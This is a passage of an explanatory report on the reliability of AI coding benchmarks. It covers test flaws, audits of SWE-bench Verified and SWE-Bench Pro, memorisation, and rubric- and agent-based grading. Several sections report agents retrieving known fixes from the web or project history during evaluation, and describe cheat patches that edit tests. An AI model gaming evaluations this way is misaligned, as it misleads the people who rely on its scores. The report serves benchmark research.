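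OpenAI gives an example of an overly strict test from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for these diagrams to include the types that programmers have declared. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A solution that produced correct diagrams without a function of that name would fail with an import error before any test ran.

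Its example of an underspecified prompt comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

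### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the description, and 5.1% had other serious faults.

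OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, or 16.4%. That is still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 14 tasks lower.

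A model can exceed the ceiling because some flawed tasks can still be solved. For example, the model might choose the name `get_annotation` by luck. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen some of the solutions in training.

OpenAI sells models that compete on SWE-bench Verified, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But it also helped create the benchmark, and the audit showed that its own 2024 screening had missed many bad tasks.

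### Loosening and tightening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found the same problem without using OpenAI's reviewers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%), and these tasks were flagged. On a separate set of tasks that people had already assessed, the two models together caught 89% of the bad tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. That set contained mostly clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

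In one flagged task, a Django date picker crashes when it receives an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the hidden test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user submitted would fail, even though the date picker already handles other invalid dates this way.

Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 failed fixes for the flagged tasks from the 30 best public submissions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and kept a new version only if the old code still failed it and both the reference solution and the fixes that had passed before still passed. Under the loosened tests, 61% of the failed fixes passed. For comparison, they also had Claude loosen the tests for unflagged tasks, and 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks passed, most of them on five tasks.

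If every newly accepted fix is correct, each of the 30 submissions should gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. These gains are upper bounds, because a looser test can also accept wrong fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped flag the tasks, so the regrading isn't fully independent evidence.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that makes the tests harder to pass. It adds tests for parts of the change that the original tests never run. It also writes plausible but wrong fixes and adds tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted fixes, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Across 30 leading submissions, that averages about 73 tasks each, or nearly 15 percentage points.

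These corrections would partly cancel out in a submission's total score, but they apply to different tasks and affect some submissions more than others. Loosening the tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and tightening them changed the rank of all 30.

Tightening tests can also make them reject correct solutions, which is the problem that loosening is meant to fix. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests in *SWE-ABS* at first required behaviour specific to the reference solution, and the researchers had to revise or delete them. *SWE-ABS* also assumes that a correct fix must pass the developers' original tests, which the pylint task shows to be false.

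### SWE-Bench Pro and its auditors

Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI companies, built SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 to avoid several of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 secret to check later for overfitting, and took the other 276 from private code it bought from startups. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in about four files. To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task description and, where necessary, the names the tests use.

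OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. In July it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. AI agents investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken.

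Three other groups have published audits of the same public tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the startup Datacurve had a language model judge about 900 attempts at them. Aggarwal and Hu applied their flagging method to them. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark for Scale AI and Reflection AI.

| Auditor | What it examined | Result | Interest in the outcome |
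|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 200 or 249 broken | Sells models that people compare on the benchmark |
| Datacurve | Attempts at 30 random tasks | 24% correct but rejected, 8.5% wrong but accepted | Makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark |
| Aggarwal and Hu | The descriptions and tests of all 731 tasks | 258 with tests that go beyond the description | University researchers with no obvious stake |
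| Dan and colleagues | All 731 tasks | 391 repaired and 89 removed | Scale AI made the original benchmark |

The audits count different things. About half of Dan and colleagues' 480 repairs and removals were for problems with the grading software, such as scripts that ran out of memory, rather than with what the tests required. They repaired or removed 141 tasks because of unstated requirements and 34 because of weak tests.

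Datacurve's own website gives slightly different error rates, 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat says that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which matches the sum of the two rates it reports, so those rates are probably shares of all attempts. If so, the benchmark's scores were about 16 percentage points too low on average. Datacurve's judge could also have made mistakes, and the company had a competing product to promote.

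Datacurve says DeepSWE's tests give the wrong verdict on less than 2% of attempts. However, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its tests, and four failed. The cause could be bad tasks, unreliable tests or a change in the software environment.

The auditors also disagree about which fault is most common. An independent programmer reviewed 100 random tasks with Claude's help in February and found weak tests more often than any other problem. One task is to let people register for a forum without an email address, but its tests always include an address. OpenAI may have found fewer weak tests because its filter focused on failed attempts, where rejected correct solutions are easier to notice than accepted wrong ones. Datacurve counted attempts instead of tasks, so it would miss a weak test that no wrong solution in its sample passed.

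### How models passed 80% of a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken

The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound if OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks is right, and only 482 if its higher count is. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one.

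Weak tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier than it should be. Low coverage was the main problem in about 30 tasks according to OpenAI's agents and 69 according to its engineers. Adding these to the sound tasks raises the ceiling to 77% or 75%, respectively, still below the best score. At least 26 of the passes, or 36 by the engineers' count, must therefore have come from tasks that OpenAI considered unfair to the solver.

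A model can pass an unfair task by making the same choice as the developer. This seems to happen quite often. In Aggarwal and Hu's results, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average. In each case, the model may have guessed correctly, inferred the choice from nearby code, or already known the developer's solution.

Dan and colleagues showed that many of the remaining failures came from information missing from the task descriptions. In one task, software has to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the hidden test requires the name "Sample" for an application whose folder is "Sample.app". The original description left out the instruction to remove ".app", and no model passed. Once the description included it, every model they tested passed. In a set of 27 repaired descriptions, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier system had failed,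 and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark, which leaves too little room to measure whether a better reasoning model would do better on ordinary project tasks. The repairs also made the tasks more like contest problems, because the engineers usually left the hidden tests alone and added the missing requirement to the description. If they couldn't, they removed the task. Adding requirements is fairer to the model, but it removes some of the ambiguity that makes software work different from contests.

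### Fixes that models remember

A public bug fix can appear in a model's training data many times, as code, in release notes and in discussions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to elicit memorized details of SWE-bench Verified from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or task descriptions.

Two of the published examples concern Django. In the first, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's number and part of its title, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the developers had added. The condition also covers a missing password, which the title doesn't mention, though a good programmer could guess most of the condition from the title. In the second, Gemini received only the task's number, yet it reproduced the change to Django's rule for valid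 usernames almost character for character and correctly named the lines where it belonged.

Recalling a fix in response to questions doesn't prove that a model uses it when solving the task. One example from OpenAI is stronger evidence of such use. A Django task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought while working on the task included the correct statement that such a setting had probably been added around version 4.1.

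Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity raises scores. They disguised the codebases in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

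The disguise could have lowered scores by making the code harder to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks created after the models' release. The models took more steps with the disguise but solved about as many tasks as they did without it. This suggests that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came mostly from losing familiar cues. Some of that familiarity may be ordinary knowledge of Django, which would help with work on Django but not on a company's private code.

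Scale AI tried to limit contamination by choosing public codebases with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code under the same terms. It expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons. This may have helped, since in February OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro and no model that could reproduce a whole fix. But the code is still public, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their repairs don't address memorisation.

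Newer models may also have memorized more code. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models build whole programs from a specification, and researchers count how many overlapping 12-token sequences in each program also occur in the original public codebase. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models did not reach half on any task. Standard code that every programmer writes the same way would produce some matches for all the models, not just these three.

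Results differ between benchmarks, however. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that successful solutions shared too little with the developers' code to suggest word-for-word copying. It also reports that Anthropic checks SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for memorised tasks and excludes suspected ones from its headline scores.

### Fixes that agents look up

An agent with tools can look up a fix during the test instead of remembering it. Jain's June 2026 study for Cursor also measured how often this happens. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model usually found the fix on the public web and sometimes in the project history that came with the task. When Jain closed off both sources, the model's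 score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model's score of 87.1% is about 637 tasks, and it retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. When access was closed, it lost only about 103 tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of the 401 without help. If it had needed the fix every time, its score would have fallen to 32%. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a leading model that had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks. With access blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds.

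Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code that agents can't look up. But Composer 2.5's score fell more than any other model's in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Other groups noticed the same leak. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains how the center closed it in its own tests. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that models exploit it to very different degrees, and recommends reporting scores from a version without the leak.

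Some models look up fixes often enough to distort comparisons between laboratories. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 took the fix from the project history in about 18% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 25%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Jain also found that closing access generally lowered GPT models' scores less than other models' scores. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one percentage point, so in Jain's tests that model either rarely looked up a fix or rarely needed one.

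In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied solutions. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 73, according to The Decoder. DeepSWE also has larger tasks and different tests, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to copying alone.

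### Errors that hide transfer and errors that imitate it

Suppose a model solves a share *p* of a benchmark's tasks correctly, and the tests reject a share *s* of correct solutions and accept a share *w* of wrong ones. Its measured score is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

If contest training raises *p* by Δ*p* and the error rates stay the same, the measured score rises by only Δ*p*(1 − *s* − *w*). With *s* = 0.24 and *w* = 0.085, a true gain of six percentage points would raise the measured score by about four. If Datacurve's figures are shares of all attempts, *s* and *w* are higher and the measured gain would be even smaller.

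Overly strict tests and underspecified or misleading prompts can hide transfer. The effect is probably strongest for the best models. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved, but 85% of those that none had solved. A model that becomes better at reasoning may write correct fixes for many of the unsolved tasks and get no credit.

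Weak tests also reduce a measured gain if *w*, the share of wrong solutions that pass, stays the same. But if training makes a model's wrong solutions more nearly complete, *w* will rise, and so will the model's score, even if it solves no more tasks correctly.

Contamination and answer retrieval can look like transfer, because newer models tend to be better at contests and may also remember more fixes or be better at finding them. In Jain's SWE-bench Multilingual results at maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the usual set-up, but only 6.0 points higher when neither could look up the fix. Comparing the usual scores with the models' contest results would therefore have overstated the improvement on project tasks by a factor of about two and a half.

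These problems affect some kinds of study less than others. Contamination and retrieval can't easily explain the small gain from contest training in Nemotron-Cascade, because the models had seen much the same public code before and after that stage and couldn't search the web. Strict tests could have hidden part of the gain, but correcting for the error rates in the example above would raise it only from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.9.

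Looking up answers is unlikely to have affected OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-preview, because it used Agentless, which doesn't let a model browse. It is harder to rule out that the models saw the answers in training. Comparisons of recent agents from different laboratories are the least reliable, because the agents differ in their training data, their tools and how often they look for the answer.

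### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that was cleaner than the rest.

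Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, but didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. A private benchmark is less likely to leak, but outsiders can't tell whether its tests are fair.

OpenAI's own audits would not meet this standard, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't remove the broken tasks from old scores, or check whether a gain on SWE-bench Verified came mainly from the 82 flawed ones. A list of sound tasks would be especially useful for the transfer question, because researchers could rescore models they had already tested without running them again.

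Publishing a complete audit trail for a public benchmark would reveal the tests' unstated requirements. If that information entered the training data of future models, they could learn exactly what to write. Organisers could avoid most of this risk by naming the flawed tasks but keeping the missing details private until they retire the benchmark.

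## Grading by rubrics, testing agents and maintainers

Even a flawless hidden test checks only what the code does when it runs. In the invented online shop, one solver might put the rule about shipped orders in code that both the website and the mobile app use, while another might write the rule separately for each. Both solutions would pass the same tests, but if the shop later decides that a half-shipped order counts as shipped, a developer could easily update one copy of the rule and miss the other. Tests also don't show whether people can read the code, or whether the solver rewrote files unrelated to the request.

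The audits found that fixed tests can also reject good solutions that differ from the developer's. For example, a test that checks for a pop-up would reject a solution that shows a note in place of the cancel button.

### Fixes that passed the tests but failed review

The most direct way to judge these qualities is to ask the people who run a project whether they would accept the code. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025. The fixes covered 95 tasks, and 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing which fixes came from a model, and either accepted each fix or asked for changes.

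Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the score on the hidden tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

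METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes. That rate is based on only 47 fixes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the fix didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Some rejections therefore point to weak tests rather than bad style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing fixes didn't properly solve the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

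The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it isn't clear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. This is weak evidence against the audits that found many overly strict tests, because METR didn't choose the issues at random, and even in a random sample, one such case in 27 would be compatible with a rate of up to 19%.

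The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge.

### Maintainers' standards as written criteria

Having four maintainers review every new model is impractical. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down their standards in advance. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the code. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

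Many of the criteria are ordinary tests, but FrontierCode also has other kinds of check:

- A scope check limits which files the solution may change and how much it may add.
- The grader runs the solver's own tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- A language model reads the changes and judges style and design.
- If a solution uses different names from the reference solution, another language model adapts the tests to it before they run. This could have rescued correct solutions to the pylint task, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`.

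One task shows how working code can still fail. A C++ program prints warnings from many places, and the model is asked to send them all through a new function. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. This fails a blocker, so the whole solution scores zero. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, though another engineer might have asked for a correction without failing the whole solution.

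Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in the original results, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's grader makes 81% fewer errors than its rivals, but their post describes this figure inconsistently, first as a lower rate of accepting wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's, and later as fewer false acceptances and false rejections than other leading benchmarks. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so an outside check would be useful.

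According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version also gives zero to any attempt that unfairly looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the quality requirements again and made the tasks larger. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third among the six to last. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so the stricter grading may not have caused these changes.

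### ExpertCrowd-SWE's partial credit

ExpertCrowd-SWE, from the freelancing network Toptal, has similar aims to FrontierCode but gives much more credit for incomplete work. Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write requests for changes to codebases they knew well, excluding bugs that someone had already fixed in public. The final 100 tasks come from 17 engineers and cover 87 projects in 11 languages. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Toptal has released 24 tasks and keeps the other 76 private to limit contamination.

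Each task has a list of criteria, usually about ten, with weights that add up to 1. If a solution's score on criterion *i* is *cᵢ* and the weight is *wᵢ*, its total is normally

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *wₙcₙ*.

Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails one can't score above a cap, such as 0.6. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are unweighted conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged. A solution that fails a gate scores zero.

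Suppose the rules in the shop task have weights of 0.4 for the website, 0.3 for the mobile app and 0.3 for the message to the customer, and the app's rule is a blocker with a cap of 0.6. A solution that fails only the app's rule would score 0.7, which the cap reduces to 0.6. In FrontierCode, the same solution would score zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). Only 26.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full credit, so most of their work was partly right. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, earning full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks to Claude Opus 5.5's nine, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47 against 36).

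Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated attempts that hit the limit on steps or output. This happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and never with GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 attempts had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. That is the worst case, since an unfinished attempt might still have earned partial credit.

Blockers and gates reduced the scores of about one attempt in ten. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9, and the ranking of the seven models would have stayed the same. Nearly all the criteria are checked by running the code. Those that depend on a language model's judgement make up less than 1% of the total weight, so the grades are more repeatable but reveal little about whether the code is easy to read.

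### What control patches measure

A control patch is a solution whose correct grade the task's author already knows. For every ExpertCrowd-SWE task, the reference solution must score 1, while the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment must score 0. Nearly half of the tasks have further controls:

| Control patch | Tasks | Required result | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid solution that differs from the reference | 35 | Pass | Rejecting correct work |
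| A cheat, such as editing the tests or handling only the inputs they use | 30 | Fail | Accepting wrong work |
| A lazy solution that does little or nothing | 42 | Low score | Giving too much credit |

The alternative solutions matter most for fairness. A grader that required one particular function name would always accept the reference solution, so only a different valid solution would reveal the fault.

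In principle, control patches can also measure how often a grader makes mistakes. If it rejects *k* of *n* valid patches, the estimated share of correct solutions that it rejects is *k*/*n*. The cheats and lazy solutions give the same kind of estimate for wrong solutions that it accepts. If the grader makes no mistakes on *n* patches, the true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

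at 95% confidence. With one alternative solution for each of 35 tasks, that limit is about 8%.

However, this calculation requires patches that the grader's author hasn't used to improve the grader. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, a grader must classify all the controls correctly before release, so its final error count on them is always zero. A fair estimate would need new solutions, such as the models' own attempts, each judged independently of the grader. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check a sample of attempts and to publish how often it disagrees with the graders.

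### Tests written to suit each solution

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives the solver more freedom because some of the tests are written after the solver has finished. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, built the benchmark with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and half of the tasks are private. The requests resemble messages between colleagues. One bug report has 549 characters, while the SWE-Bench Pro task that Snorkel AI shows beside it has 5,888.

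In one task, the solver has to let Harbor, a program for evaluating AI agents, run tests with several steps. The human developer had Harbor recognise such a test by a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. A fixed test would have to require one name. Snorkel AI instead uses a validation agent, a coding agent that tests other agents' work:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to test without fixing the names, such as whether the steps run in the right order. The solver never sees it.
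2. The validation agent reads the finished solution, finds out which names and formats it uses, and writes test scripts to match.
3. A language model reviews the scripts and can ask for corrections. It can also discard the trial if the scripts are invalid or seem designed to help the solution pass.
4. The scripts run on several cases, and their results determine the grade without any further judgement by a model.

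Ordinary tests written in advance still check behaviour with a fixed form, such as whether Harbor's older single-step tests continue to work. Snorkel AI also allows tests for some unstated requirements, namely that the solver should follow established practices that affect how the codebase works and general good practice that has no sensible alternative. For example, code that could return 20 million records at once can fail even if nobody asked for a limit.

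Snorkel AI first assumed that a strong agent could write these tests from a single prompt, but the agents made many different mistakes. It now checks the validation agent on every task by running it three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty change, and rejects the task unless all six results are correct.

Three runs will catch a validation agent that often goes wrong, but one that wrongly rejects the reference solution 10% of the time would still pass this part of the check 73% of the time. The check may also miss the mistakes that matter most. For example, an agent that tends to assume the reference solution's folder name will pass all three runs and then reject valid solutions that use a different name. Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, mentions this type of error and says the team also tries several reference solutions.

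After the tests, two language models judge whether the code is tidy and fits the project. They compare it with the reference solution, and only clearly poor code fails. Snorkel AI says it set the thresholds by comparing with human reviewers, but it doesn't report how often the models agreed with the reviewers.

### Agents that run and inspect the finished work

Other graders use the software much as a customer would. In Vibe Code Bench, an AI agent clicks through each finished web application in a browser. It can notice a Submit button that never becomes active, which is easy to miss when reading code. But the agent's own errors can look like faults in the application. If it doesn't scroll far enough to see a button, it may report that the button is missing.

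*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of testing with a rubric and reports how well candidate graders agree with people. The benchmark has 60 tasks, most of them in private codebases, and 1,287 criteria. The grader, GPT-6 Sol working as an agent, reads a record of everything the solver did, runs the code, and treats the results of any fixed tests as evidence rather than as the grade. In 17 tasks, it can also open the application in a browser and take screenshots. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 52.2% of its attempts passing.

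In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Claude had come across the existing code. The project now had two systems for the same feature, and no test of the new system would have revealed the duplication.

Heiner and colleagues compared three possible graders with software engineers on five tasks:

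| | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the first engineer on 293 verdicts | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement on the better of two attempts | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

On individual criteria, the models agreed with the first engineer about as often as the second engineer did. However, whenever all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before deciding, which may have made their decisions more similar to the models' and to each other's. The table also leaves out GPT-6 Sol, the grader the benchmark uses, which was judged in an internal comparison to be about as good as the leading graders and much cheaper.

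A grader and an engineer can agree on most individual criteria but still disagree on many whole attempts. A task has about six criteria that an attempt must meet to pass. If the grader and engineer agree on each one 86% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only about 40% of the time. They will often still reach the same overall result, because missing any one criterion fails the attempt. But a single mistaken verdict can fail an attempt that should have passed.

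### Cost, repeatability and bias

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted criteria that run the code (ExpertCrowd-SWE) | Engineers' time to build each task, then little | High, because the graders avoid randomness | Towards solutions that the author foresaw |
| Maintainers' rubric with some model judgements (FrontierCode) | Over 40 hours per task, then little | Lower where a language model judges | Towards one maintainer's taste |
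| Tests written for each solution (Senior SWE-Bench) | Typically 6% more tokens and 11% more time per attempt | The tests can differ from run to run | Towards the reference solution's design |
| An agent that runs and inspects the work (*sudo L7*) | An agent session for every attempt | Uncertain, because the agent grades each attempt once | Towards models from the grader's own developer |
| Review by maintainers (METR) | Paid expert time for every solution | Low: 32% of already merged fixes failed | Towards human fixes that reviewers recognise |

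FrontierCode's 40 hours per task come to at least 6,000 hours in total, but Cognition can grade new models without paying the maintainers again. METR would need new reviews for each model. Some of METR's maintainers may have recognised the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. This would have inflated both the 68% acceptance rate and the adjusted gap.

Language models can favour their own writing, which matters in *sudo L7* because OpenAI makes both the grader and two of the models being graded. The top three are all Claude models, so any such favouritism didn't decide first place, but it could have reduced their lead. Snorkel AI averages the judgements of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. That may offset favouritism between those two companies, but a Google model would still be at a disadvantage if both judges favoured their own developer's style.

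### Does stricter grading widen the gap with contests?

Stricter grading lowers project scores but not contest scores, so it makes models look further behind on project work. There is weaker evidence that it also makes their improvement on that work look slower, which is what matters for transfer. In METR's study, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

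GPT-5 is a more specific comparison because it did so well at the collegiate programming finals. On METR's 95 tasks, the maintainers reviewed 61 GPT-5 fixes that had passed the tests, nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model had an even chance of completing. Based on the tests, this was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but based on the maintainers' decisions it was only 2 and 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but in this case human review clearly made the stronger contest model look worse.

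Senior SWE-Bench doesn't show the same pattern. It reports how often each model's code worked, and how often it worked and also met the quality standards:

| Model | Code works | Works and meets quality standards | Share of working solutions that meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
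| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose generation of models won at AtCoder, scored 8.4 points below Claude Opus 5 on working code but was level with it when code quality also counted. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the gap may have closed by chance. Still, the results don't suggest that models that do well in contests always lose more under stricter grading.

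Gains from contest training may transfer less to code quality than to working code, because a contest judge only runs the program. The training therefore gives a model no direct reward for clear names, small changes or reusing existing project code. None of these studies graded a model before and after contest training, so they can't show whether it improves code quality, harms it or leaves it unchanged.
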